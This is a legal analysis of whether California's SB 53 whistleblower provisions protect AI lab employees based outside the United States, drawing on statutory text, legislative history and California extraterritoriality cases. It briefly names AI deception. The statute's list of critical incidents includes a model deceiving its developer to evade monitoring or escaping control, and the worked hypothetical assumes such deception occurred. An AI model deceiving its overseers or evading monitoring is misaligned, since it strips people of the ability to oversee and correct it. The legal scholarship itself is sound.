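# Does California's SB 53 protect AI whistleblowers who work outside the United States?

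## What does SB 53 promise whistleblowers, and why does it matter where they work?

SB 53 is a California law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most of it consists of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires companies to publish how they manage the gravest dangers of their models and to report serious incidents to the state. A shorter chapter, added to the Labor Code, protects whistleblowers, employees who risk their jobs by reporting danger or lawbreaking at their own company.

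Several of the companies that build these models are headquartered in San Francisco but have staff in many countries. The whistleblower chapter does not mention the country where an employee works, and California courts generally presume that a state statute does not apply to events outside the state. A safety researcher in London therefore cannot tell from the statute alone whether California law forbids her employer to fire her for warning the authorities about a model.

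Before SB 53, where an AI whistleblower worked hardly mattered, because California law offered little protection even in San Francisco. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

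### Who has the duty, and who has the protection

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, the core of the chapter, binds only frontier developers. The act, reproduced in full in the online AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person (in law, this includes a company) who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and the count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition applies to whoever did the training, which could be a different company from the one named on an employee's contract.

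A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. The list has probably grown since. The act does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so an employee may have to find out inside the company whether the chapter applies.

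Within such a company the chapter protects covered employees. The definition is a single line: an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death, injury or loss of property results;
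- harm follows from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this makes "responsible". LawAI points out that stolen weights are a loss of property, so on a wide reading anyone who works on information security addresses the risk of a critical safety incident, and a large share of a laboratory's staff would qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team would qualify, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI leans towards the wide reading and thinks a court may have to decide. The chapter does not cover contractors, whom laboratories rely on for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model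 misbehave) and safety evaluations. However, LawAI thinks a full-time contractor on a long engagement with one company might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

### What a covered employee may report

Section 1107.1(a) protects employees who disclose information showing that the company's work, because of a catastrophic risk, creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has violated the transparency act. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the violation, so the section can still protect an employee who turns out to be wrong.

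SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not contribute materially.

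LawAI objects that an employee can rarely calculate in advance whether a danger meets this threshold. The objection has force, because an employee who doubts that it does will hesitate to report, and the statute doesn't specify how sure she must be. A danger of 49 deaths would not qualify, and a danger of several hundred deaths might not either if they occurred at different times and in different ways. A cyberattack directed by a human is also outside the autonomous-crime category, however large. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a danger of significant harm to one person. But the whistleblower chapter is broader than the transparency act in one respect. The transparency act defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, which are those above the computing threshold, while the Labor Code chapter uses "foundation model" throughout. A covered employee may therefore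 report a danger from a smaller model, provided her employer has crossed the computing threshold with another model.

A report that the developer has violated the transparency act involves no such estimate. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, or skipped a test its own framework requires, has a specific violation to report.

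Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Section 1107.1(a) covers disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or foreign regulators. A complaint to one's own manager is protected, and most such disputes probably begin there.

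A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making one of these disclosures, and it may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents one. Section 1107.1 would therefore make an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused unenforceable only where it blocked a report to someone on the list. It would not stop the company from enforcing a promise not to criticise it in public.

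### The internal channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also run a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee can report anonymously. The company must give an employee who reports monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists internal reporting mechanisms among the duties of all frontier developers, but section 1107.1(e) imposes this duty only on large ones.

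LawAI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but she has a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 only if she had reasonable cause to believe that what she reported was true. Someone who sincerely reports a hunch and then loses her anonymity may therefore have no claim, even though she used the channel as intended.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, whereas only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the transparency act. The employee must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that her protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her, even if it was not the only or main one. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons without the report.

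This rule matters because companies seldom say they dismissed someone for making a report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Child-safety concerns would probably fall short of a catastrophic risk, so section 1107.1 may not have helped her. But when two explanations compete and the company holds most of the documents, placing the burden of proof on the employer can decide the result.

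The employee can ask a superior court for a temporary injunction before judgment, for instance to keep her in her job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must also consider how the company's conduct might deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable attorney's fees.

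The chapter itself sets no fine. The fine that commentators cite, up to $10,000 per violation, comes from existing law, which LawAI identifies as section 1102.5(f)(1) of the Labor Code. Because that is a different section, it is uncertain whether the fine applies to a report that relies only on section 1107.1, such as a report of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI calls the amount meagre compared with the $1 million per violation that a large frontier developer can owe under the transparency act, and expects the employee's own suit for damages to be a stronger deterrent. That seems right, since $10,000 is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million.

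### How section 1102.5 fits in

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, is much older and covers every industry. It protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. An engineer or an accountant at a frontier developer who learns that the company lied in a published safety report can rely on section 1102.5 without being a covered employee, because such a lie violates the transparency act. Section 1107.1(j) expressly preserves that right. Section 1102.5 does not protect warnings about dangers that violate no law, but section 1107.1 does for covered employees.

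| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Covered employees of a frontier developer | Any employee of any employer |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of the transparency act | A violation of the law |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, another employee with authority to investigate, or a public body that is holding an inquiry |
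| Fixed penalty | None in the section | Up to $10,000 per violation |

A covered employee who reports a violation of the transparency act can invoke both sections, because their remedies are cumulative. Under section 1107.1(b), a frontier developer also may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects. The overlap matters for staff abroad because courts have had time to consider the reach of section 1102.5, while section 1107.1 is new.

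### The state of the law in December 2026

The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California § 1107* (2025), a page in Counsel Stack's online collection of American law. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the text that the legislature enacted and lists no amendments.

California's legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy at the end of its 2026 session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (Mondaq, 2026) highlights new rules for AI auditors, data brokers and chatbots that talk to children. K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update For 2027* (2026) opens with limits on automated dismissal decisions and workplace surveillance. None of these measures changes SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so it appears to stand as enacted. But these law-firm roundups are selective, and an employee who plans to rely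 on section 1102.5 in 2027 should check the official code for changes that take effect on 1 January.

A federal measure could displace the chapter. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. So far no federal statute preempts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws without one: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws, a White House framework, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force has since become part of a larger one. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group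 EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to set state law aside. However a court might rule on the administration's theories, an executive order to sue over state laws does not repeal them.

Congress could override SB 53 by statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, went to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reports, but it does not list whistleblower protection. Still, if Congress displaced the transparency act, there would be no violations of it to report, and covered employees would be protected only when reporting catastrophic danger. An earlier House draft went further. Its supporting document, quoted by Roll Call, listed California's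 frontier safety law among those the bill would have "federalized" and whistleblower standards among the matters that belong at federal level.

The pressure has since eased. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, is rewriting it to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

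A separate Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would give federal protection to current and former employees of AI companies and to the companies' independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending on 5 November. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

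### Four employees

American AI labs do a good deal of their work outside the United States. OpenAI announced its first foreign office, in London, in June 2023, then offices in Dublin later that year and Tokyo in April 2024. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a Californian company, has its headquarters in London. Computing is moving abroad too. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. People who work in these places can have very different legal ties to California, as four hypothetical employees show.

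The traveller is a safety researcher who lives and works in San Francisco. Her employer, a California company, sends her to a foreign training site for three weeks, and she makes her report there.

The company also hired the secondee in California, keeps him on its California payroll, and has posted him to London for two years. He and the traveller have the same employer, but he does his daily work in another country.

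The local hire has a foreign employer as well as a foreign workplace. The laboratory recruited her in London, and her contract is with its UK subsidiary. She has never worked in California, though the parent company may well have trained the model whose safety she tests.

The divided worker has a California employer but no fixed place of work. He splits his time between San Francisco, Dublin and Tokyo and spends no more than half of it in any one city.

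To compare only the effect of geography, suppose that all four test the same model for dangerous behaviour, a job that makes each of them a covered employee even on a narrow reading of the term. Each has reasonable cause to believe that the model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, that this creates a catastrophic danger, and that the company has failed to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Each tells the California Attorney General and loses their job within the month. If all four had worked in San Francisco for the California company, each would have claims under sections 1107.1 and 1102.5.

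## Does the text of SB 53 say anything about geography?

SB 53 contains no rule about where a protected employee must work. Its definitions do not refer to employment in California, and its duties do not refer to conduct outside the state. Read literally, section 1107.1 does not distinguish between a safety researcher in San Francisco and one in London. The lack of a rule is a disadvantage for staff abroad, because California courts presume that a statute applies only within the state unless there is evidence otherwise. An employee who loses a job in London therefore has to show from the act's wording, purpose or history that it applies there.

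### The few references to place

The act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, describe California as "leading the world" in AI and mention benefits for "Californians and the California economy". When they discuss danger, they refer only to "the public". Findings create no rights, though a court may use them to work out a statute's purpose. These findings are compatible with either answer on whether the act protects whistleblowers who work outside the United States.

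The words "this state" appear once in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in a sentence that lets an employee add the remedies in section 1107.1 to those under "all other laws of this state". That sentence identifies section 1107.1 as a California law but does not affect who may use it.

An employee may petition for an injunction in the superior court "in any county" where the violation allegedly occurred, or where "the person" resides or transacts business. The person must be the employer, since the employee then has to serve notice on it. The counties are California's, which suggests that the drafters pictured a dismissal inside the state. But the clause would also let the secondee petition in San Francisco, where his employer does business, over a dismissal that took effect in London. That would not settle which law applies, because California courts often hear disputes governed by another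 jurisdiction's law. The drafters also appear to have taken the wording from section 1102.61 of the Labor Code, which provides the injunction for retaliation under section 1102.5, so they probably did not choose it with foreign offices in mind.

### The definition of a frontier developer

Whether a company is a frontier developer depends only on computing power, so a laboratory in Hangzhou can meet the definition as easily as one in San Francisco. The legislative papers partly support this reading. *SB 53* (2025), the 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a letter the committee quotes, trade associations seeking amendments complained that the revenue threshold would let companies like DeepSeek escape, but they did not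 suggest that a company would escape by being in China.

The definition of a frontier developer determines who owes the duty but leaves open which employees can claim it. If the definition set the reach of the whole chapter, a Chinese laboratory with no office in California would have to notify its safety researchers in Hangzhou of their rights under the California Labor Code, and a superior court could order it to reinstate them. The Legislature can hardly have intended that, so the chapter must have an implicit territorial limit that the definition does not supply.

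### The notice clause

Section 1107.1(d) comes closest to mentioning a foreign office. It requires a frontier developer to give "all covered employees" clear notice of their rights under the section. The developer can keep a notice posted in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer", give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each of them acknowledges it.

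Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes a duty to notify "all employees" and treats both posting and annual notice as compulsory. The codified text on Counsel Stack does not support either point. "All employees" comes from the California Legislature's draft of 27 February 2025, which the Legislature later narrowed to covered employees. That change weakens the case that the law reaches abroad. The earlier wording would suggest a duty to the company's whole workforce, wherever it was. The duty now depends on the definition of a covered employee, which is where a court would place any territorial limit it implied.

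The rest of the argument is still reasonable. An office in London is a workplace, the company may well maintain it, and a researcher who works from home in Lisbon works remotely. It would be odd to post a notice of rights in the secondee's office if he had none.

However, the argument rests entirely on general words. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that generic terms such as "any" and "every" do not rebut the similar presumption that governs federal statutes. California's courts apply their own presumption, but the reasoning carries over. Most statutes contain words like these, and if they were enough, the presumption would almost never apply. "Remotely" also has an ordinary domestic meaning, since many San Francisco employees work from home in Oakland. And a company that chooses the annual written notice does not have to consider which workplaces it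 maintains.

### Harm abroad and the purpose of the act

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm anywhere, so fifty-one deaths in Manila would satisfy it as well as fifty-one in Los Angeles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the March version of the bill, warns of consequences for "millions, if not billions, of people". The law protects a researcher in San Francisco who warns of deaths in Manila, but it does not follow that it protects a researcher who works in Manila, even if the deaths she warns of would be in San Francisco.

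The act's purpose offers a better argument for covering workers abroad. The Senate committee argued mainly that most public bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information, and that whistleblowers are often the last line of defence when a company puts growth or profit ahead of public welfare. Fairness to employees was not its main concern. The committee's reasoning applies wherever the insider works. An employee hired abroad may be the only person who saw the model deceive its developer, and her silence would endanger Californians as much as the silence of a colleague in San Francisco. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

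This is the strongest case for protection abroad in the text and the committee papers, but it's probably not enough. Read as broadly as possible, the purpose would also cover the researchers in Hangzhou. An advocate could propose a narrower rule that protects anyone, in any country, who works on a model that a company develops in California. All four example employees might then qualify. The rule is sensible, but nothing in the act expresses it, and a court that adopted it would be writing the missing clause itself. Instructions to construe a statute liberally are common in California law, but they direct courts to read the existing words generously, which is of limited help when there are no words on the subject.

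### How the Legislature writes when it means to cross the border

California's Legislature has passed laws that cover work done outside the state. The best example in the Labor Code is section 3600.5, on workers' compensation. It entitles an employee who "has been hired or is regularly employed in the state" to compensation under California law for an injury on the job elsewhere. If SB 53 used that test, most of the uncertainty would disappear. The traveller would qualify because she regularly works in San Francisco, and the secondee because the company hired him in California. The divided worker would qualify if he was also hired in California. The local hire would not, since a British company recruited her in London and she has never worked in California.

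More recently, in 2023, the Legislature strengthened California's ban on non-compete agreements by adding section 16600.5 to the Business and Professions Code. The section forbids employers from trying to enforce a void agreement even if "the employment was maintained outside of California". SB 53, which followed two years later, forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting, but it has no comparable phrase.

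The Legislature has also limited AI laws by geography. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), existing law requires developers to publish information about training data for generative AI systems that are available "to Californians to use". A lawyer for the local hire could use this to argue that the Legislature deliberately left such a limit out of SB 53.

A statute's silence about geography is never conclusive either way. The Legislature had a practical reason to define the reach of workers' compensation, because an insurance scheme must specify in advance which injuries it covers. It may not have felt the same need when it banned retaliation. But under the presumption against extraterritoriality, an employee abroad needs an affirmative sign that the Legislature meant to protect her, and the absence of a geographic limit is not one.

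New York's law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), does have a geographic scope clause. The bill that both houses passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in New York. The state has since rewritten much of the act to follow SB 53. The amended version appears to keep the limit, though anyone relying on it should check the official text. Such a clause would do little to settle whether staff abroad are protected, because it concerns the location of the model. If SB 53 had the same clause for California, a model built in San Francisco would satisfy it for all four employees, but the parties would still have to argue about whether a person dismissed in London had any protection.

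New York is also a poor precedent because later versions of its RAISE Act appear to have dropped the whistleblower chapter. The Assembly privacy committee said the act protected whistleblowers who are employees or contractors and set penalties of $10,000 per violation, but it cited an early print of the bill. Without that chapter, a laboratory employee in New York would depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

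### Reporting to a British or European regulator

Staff abroad face a further difficulty, separate from the presumption. Section 1107.1(a) lists only the California Attorney General and federal authorities as recipients of disclosures outside the company.

Throughout SB 53, "federal" refers to the United States government, so a German federal agency would not count. Neither would Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, or the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules on general-purpose models. A researcher in London or Dublin might most naturally approach one of these bodies, but section 1107.1 wouldn't protect her report. Nor would it protect such a report from the traveller, whose job is in San Francisco. All four example employees avoided this problem by writing to the California Attorney General.

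The internal recipients (a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate) are easier to reach from abroad. A manager in London has authority over a local hire even if the manager has never been to California, so telling the manager satisfies this part of the section. A covered employee may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the section doesn't require her to call from inside the state.

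Cases in which a worker reports both internally and to a foreign regulator will be harder. Suppose the secondee tells his manager about the deception on Monday and the AI Security Institute on Tuesday, and the company dismisses him on Friday. If section 1107.1 applies to him at all, he needs to show only that Monday's report contributed to the dismissal. The company might reply that it dismissed him for Tuesday's report, but it would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons." The section does not settle whether a report to a foreign regulator is a legitimate reason for dismissal, though it would be difficult to argue that it is if British law forbids dismissing him for it.

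The transparency act is less restrictive about who can receive the company's own reports. A developer must warn of an imminent danger within 24 hours, and the warning can go to any appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". If the danger is in Britain, that agency may well be British. A company could therefore have a duty to warn a foreign authority, while section 1107.1 would not protect its employee for warning the same one. An employee who reports to California's Attorney General instead cannot be sure that the warning will reach that authority. The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the act does not mention foreign governments.

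Section 1102.5 has a wider list of recipients. It protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, so the wording covers the AI Office. But the report must be about a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. If the local hire told the AI Office that the company had hidden an incident from California's Office of Emergency Services, her report would meet this requirement because it would concern a violation of a California statute. A report that the company had broken the EU's AI Act would not, unless the same conduct also broke American law. Neither section covers a warning to the AI Office about a catastrophic danger that breaks no American law. It is also uncertain whether a California court would accept a foreign agency as a recipient under section 1102.5, because the same presumption affects how broadly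 the section's general wording applies.

### The drafts and the committee papers

The definition of who was protected changed several times in 2025, but none of the known changes concerned geography. The February draft defined an employee as someone who performs services for wages or a salary under a contract of employment, and also included corporate officers and any contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version with a separate clause for outside organisations that help a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. The clause barred large developers from using contracts to stop those organisations, or their employees, from making disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself.

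LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records further Assembly amendments on 17 July and on 2 and 5 September. The last round removed protection for contractors. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the recent changes. The privacy committee explained that the changes addressed opponents' concerns and left third parties such as red-teamers and auditors without protection. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7.

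The removal matters for people working abroad. A lab that wants one researcher in a country where it has no company may hire her as a contractor, and it may pay specialist firms in London or elsewhere to test its models. The researcher and the firms' staff now fall outside section 1107.1 regardless of where they work, unless a court decides that a particular contractor is really an employee.

The committees do not seem to have considered employees abroad. Neither the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis nor the privacy committee's September analysis mentions territory. The privacy committee left the merits of the whistleblower chapter to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so a lawyer looking for a remark on the subject would start with that committee's analysis. Governor Newsom convened an expert group after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, and its report drew on a survey of whistleblower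 laws in several jurisdictions, including the EU. The report concluded that protection tends to depend on an appropriate topic and an established reporting procedure, and it did not list place of work as a condition.

Trade associations complained that the chapter rewrote California's whistleblower law for a single industry and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. In the passages that the privacy committee quotes, they did not object to new liabilities towards staff outside the United States. Companies with foreign offices would have had reason to object if they thought the bill created such liabilities, so their silence is slight evidence that nobody read it that way.

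One passage in the papers bears indirectly on the question. The sponsors of SB 53 told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would extend "essentially the same protections from retaliation" that already covered reports of lawbreaking to reports of catastrophic danger and of false safety statements. They were describing a change that widened the range of protected subjects and left the rest of the law largely as it was. Section 1107.1 fits that description. Its ban on retaliation resembles the one in section 1102.5, it relies on the same hotline, and it uses the burden of proof that section 1102.6 sets for claims under section 1102.5. A court that had refused to apply section 1102.5 to an employee abroad would want a reason to treat section 1107.1 differently, and the best one available is the public danger that the new section addresses.

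## How do California courts decide whether a state law reaches beyond the state?

California courts presume that the Legislature did not mean a statute to govern events outside the state. If an employee overcomes this presumption, the court may still have to choose between California law and the law of the place where she works. The California Supreme Court developed these rules in cases about a cannery worker, boat crews and software instructors. None of those cases involved a whistleblower, but a court deciding whether section 1107.1 protects someone in London would begin with them.

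### The cannery worker

The North Alaska Salmon Company had its office in San Francisco and packed fish in Alaska. It hired Oscar Anderson in San Francisco for the 1914 season, and he was injured at work in Alaska. California's Industrial Accident Commission awarded him compensation under the state's workers' compensation act. The company objected that the commission had no power over injuries outside California.

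The court at first upheld the award, reasoning that the act became part of every employment contract made in California and so protected the worker wherever the job took him. On rehearing it changed its mind. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), Justice Sloss explained that the employer's liability came from the law, not from the parties' agreement. A contract creates the employment relationship, but the law attaches duties to it whatever the contract provides. The act could therefore apply in Alaska only if the Legislature had intended it to, and Sloss found nothing in the act to show that intent.

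The secondee is in much the same position as Anderson, who also took the job in California and went to work elsewhere. Section 1107.1 is also compulsory, meaning it binds a frontier developer whether or not the employment contract mentions it. On Sloss's reasoning, then, signing the contract in California does not make the section apply in London.

California courts still use Sloss's wording of the presumption. They will not find that the Legislature meant a law to govern events outside the state unless it clearly expressed that intention or they can reasonably infer it "from the language of the act or from its purpose, subject matter or history". The California Supreme Court quoted this wording in Justice Baxter's opinion in *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999), a case about out-of-state share transactions, and later quoted it from that opinion in employment cases.

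As worded, California's test is more generous than the federal test in *Kiobel*, under which a court looks for a clear indication that a law applies abroad. A Californian employee does not need express words and can rely on an inference from a statute's purpose or subject matter. In practice, a statute's silence about location has not been enough. The act in Anderson's case made the employer liable whenever certain conditions were met and did not mention where the injury had to happen. In *Kruse v. Pillsbury* (1917), the commission had made an award to the widow of a sailor who died aboard a steamer in Washington state, and Justice Melvin treated the question as already settled.

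The court applies the presumption because legislatures generally have domestic concerns in mind, as Justice Kruger wrote in *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020), and because it avoids unintended conflicts with other sovereigns. The second reason is weaker against applying SB 53 abroad than it was against Anderson's claim. The compensation act replaced every other liability of the employer, so applying it in Alaska would have cancelled whatever rights Alaska's legislature had given injured workers. Section 1107.1 doesn't replace anything, so if it applied in London, the secondee could use it in addition to British law, and the company could obey both by not retaliating. He could fairly argue that there is no conflict to avoid. But Sloss treated the conflict as a strong sign of what the Legislature meant, and he made clear that the award would have failed in any case, because the act didn't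 extend beyond the state, either expressly or by clear implication.

In 1915 the Legislature had amended the act to cover injuries outside California if the worker was a resident and had made the contract in the state. The amendment came too late for Anderson and even counted against him, because Sloss took it as a sign that lawmakers had not thought the original act covered such injuries. Amending SB 53 to extend section 1107.1 to foreign postings could likewise hurt workers dismissed abroad before the change, because employers would cite it as evidence that the original section did not cover them.

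### Boat crews in the Santa Barbara Channel

Courts also ordinarily presume that a state statute applies everywhere within the state's borders unless there is evidence that the Legislature meant something narrower. Section 1107.1 does not specify where it applies, so these presumptions favor covering a researcher dismissed in San Francisco and weigh against covering one dismissed in London.

*Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw* (1996) did the most to establish this presumption in employment law. The case concerned the crews of boats that carried workers and supplies to oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel. The crews lived in California and were on duty for 12 hours out of every 24, at a flat daily rate with no overtime. Their employers argued that the middle of the channel was outside California. Under federal law, the state ends three nautical miles from the mainland coast,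 with a separate band of water around each island. Under California's constitution and statutes, it includes all the water between the coast and the islands. Justice Chin used the state's definition because the dispute was about the meaning of state law and there was no conflict with a federal one. The crews therefore worked in California, and its wage orders, the regulations that set overtime, protected them.

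Chin used the phrase "wage earner of California" for someone who lives in the state, is paid there and works there exclusively or principally. The wage orders presumptively protect such a person. The traveller fits the description, assuming she is paid in San Francisco. The secondee fits only part of it, because he is paid from California but lives and works in London.

The opinion is best known for a remark that did not affect the result. The wage orders contained no geographic limit and, read literally, might have applied to boats anywhere in the world. Chin did not accept that reading, but he declined to hold that the orders stopped at the border. He suggested that the Legislature might have meant them to cover California residents who leave the state for part of a normal workday and return at the end of it, and might not have meant them to cover non-residents employed by out-of-state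 businesses who enter California for part of a day. The court declined to decide these questions without fuller argument, and expressed no opinion on crews who work mainly outside the state.

The remark is the closest thing in these early cases to a statement that Californian employment law can apply outside the state without an express provision. The court only left that possibility open, and it was discussing a day trip. The remark's wording does not cover a three-week visit or a two-year posting.

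*Tidewater* also limits how a state agency can address the uncertainty. The Labor Commissioner's office had a written policy of applying the wage orders to certain boats if the crew lived in California and had signed their contracts there. The court held the policy void because the office had not followed the procedure for making regulations, and gave it no weight in interpreting the orders. A general policy on SB 53's reach would probably also be void if the office published it without following that procedure.

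### Three instructors from Colorado and Arizona

The most important of these cases involved the opposite situation, in which people from elsewhere came to California to work. The plaintiffs in the California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corporation* (2011) were three former instructors who had trained customers to use the software company's products. Donald Sullivan and Deanna Evich lived in Colorado, and Richard Burkow lived in Arizona. They worked mostly in their home states, but Oracle, which had its headquarters in California, also sent them there and to many other states. Between 2001 and 2004, Sullivan worked 74 days in California, Evich 110 and Burkow 20.

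For years Oracle had paid its instructors no overtime, on the view that they were teachers and therefore exempt. Instructors sued in 2003, and the company reclassified them and began to pay. A settlement in 2005 disposed of everything except the claims of instructors who did not live in California. A federal district court ruled for Oracle on those. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, first ruled partly for the instructors, then withdrew its opinion and sent three questions of state law to the California Supreme Court:

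1. Does California's overtime law apply to the days and weeks the three worked in California? The court answered yes.
2. Does California's unfair competition law, which allows people to recover money lost through unlawful business practices, apply to the same unpaid overtime? Yes again, because failing to pay overtime that the law requires is such a practice.
3. Does the unfair competition law apply to overtime they worked in other states, if Oracle broke the federal overtime statute there? No, not on that ground alone.

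The instructors brought the third claim under the unfair competition law instead of suing directly under the federal statute. Their lawyers explained that the federal time limit had run out, while the state law allowed four years.

The court based its first answer on the Labor Code's general wording. The overtime statute covers "any work" above the limits and gives a claim to "any employee", and another section extends the state's protections to "all individuals" employed in California. The Legislature knew how to exempt visitors, as it had for some out-of-state employers in workers' compensation, but it had not done so for overtime. The court also thought that exempting non-residents would encourage employers to bring in cheaper workers from other states.

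Oracle's main counter-argument relied on *Tidewater*. The company said that if California's overtime law followed Californians around the country, then Colorado's and Arizona's laws must be allowed to follow their residents into California. The court replied that *Tidewater* had not said California's law did this, and had only raised the possibility of a limited extension for people who leave the state during a workday. This reply won the case for the instructors, but it hurts staff abroad because it gives the sentence in *Tidewater* most favorable to them its narrowest reading.

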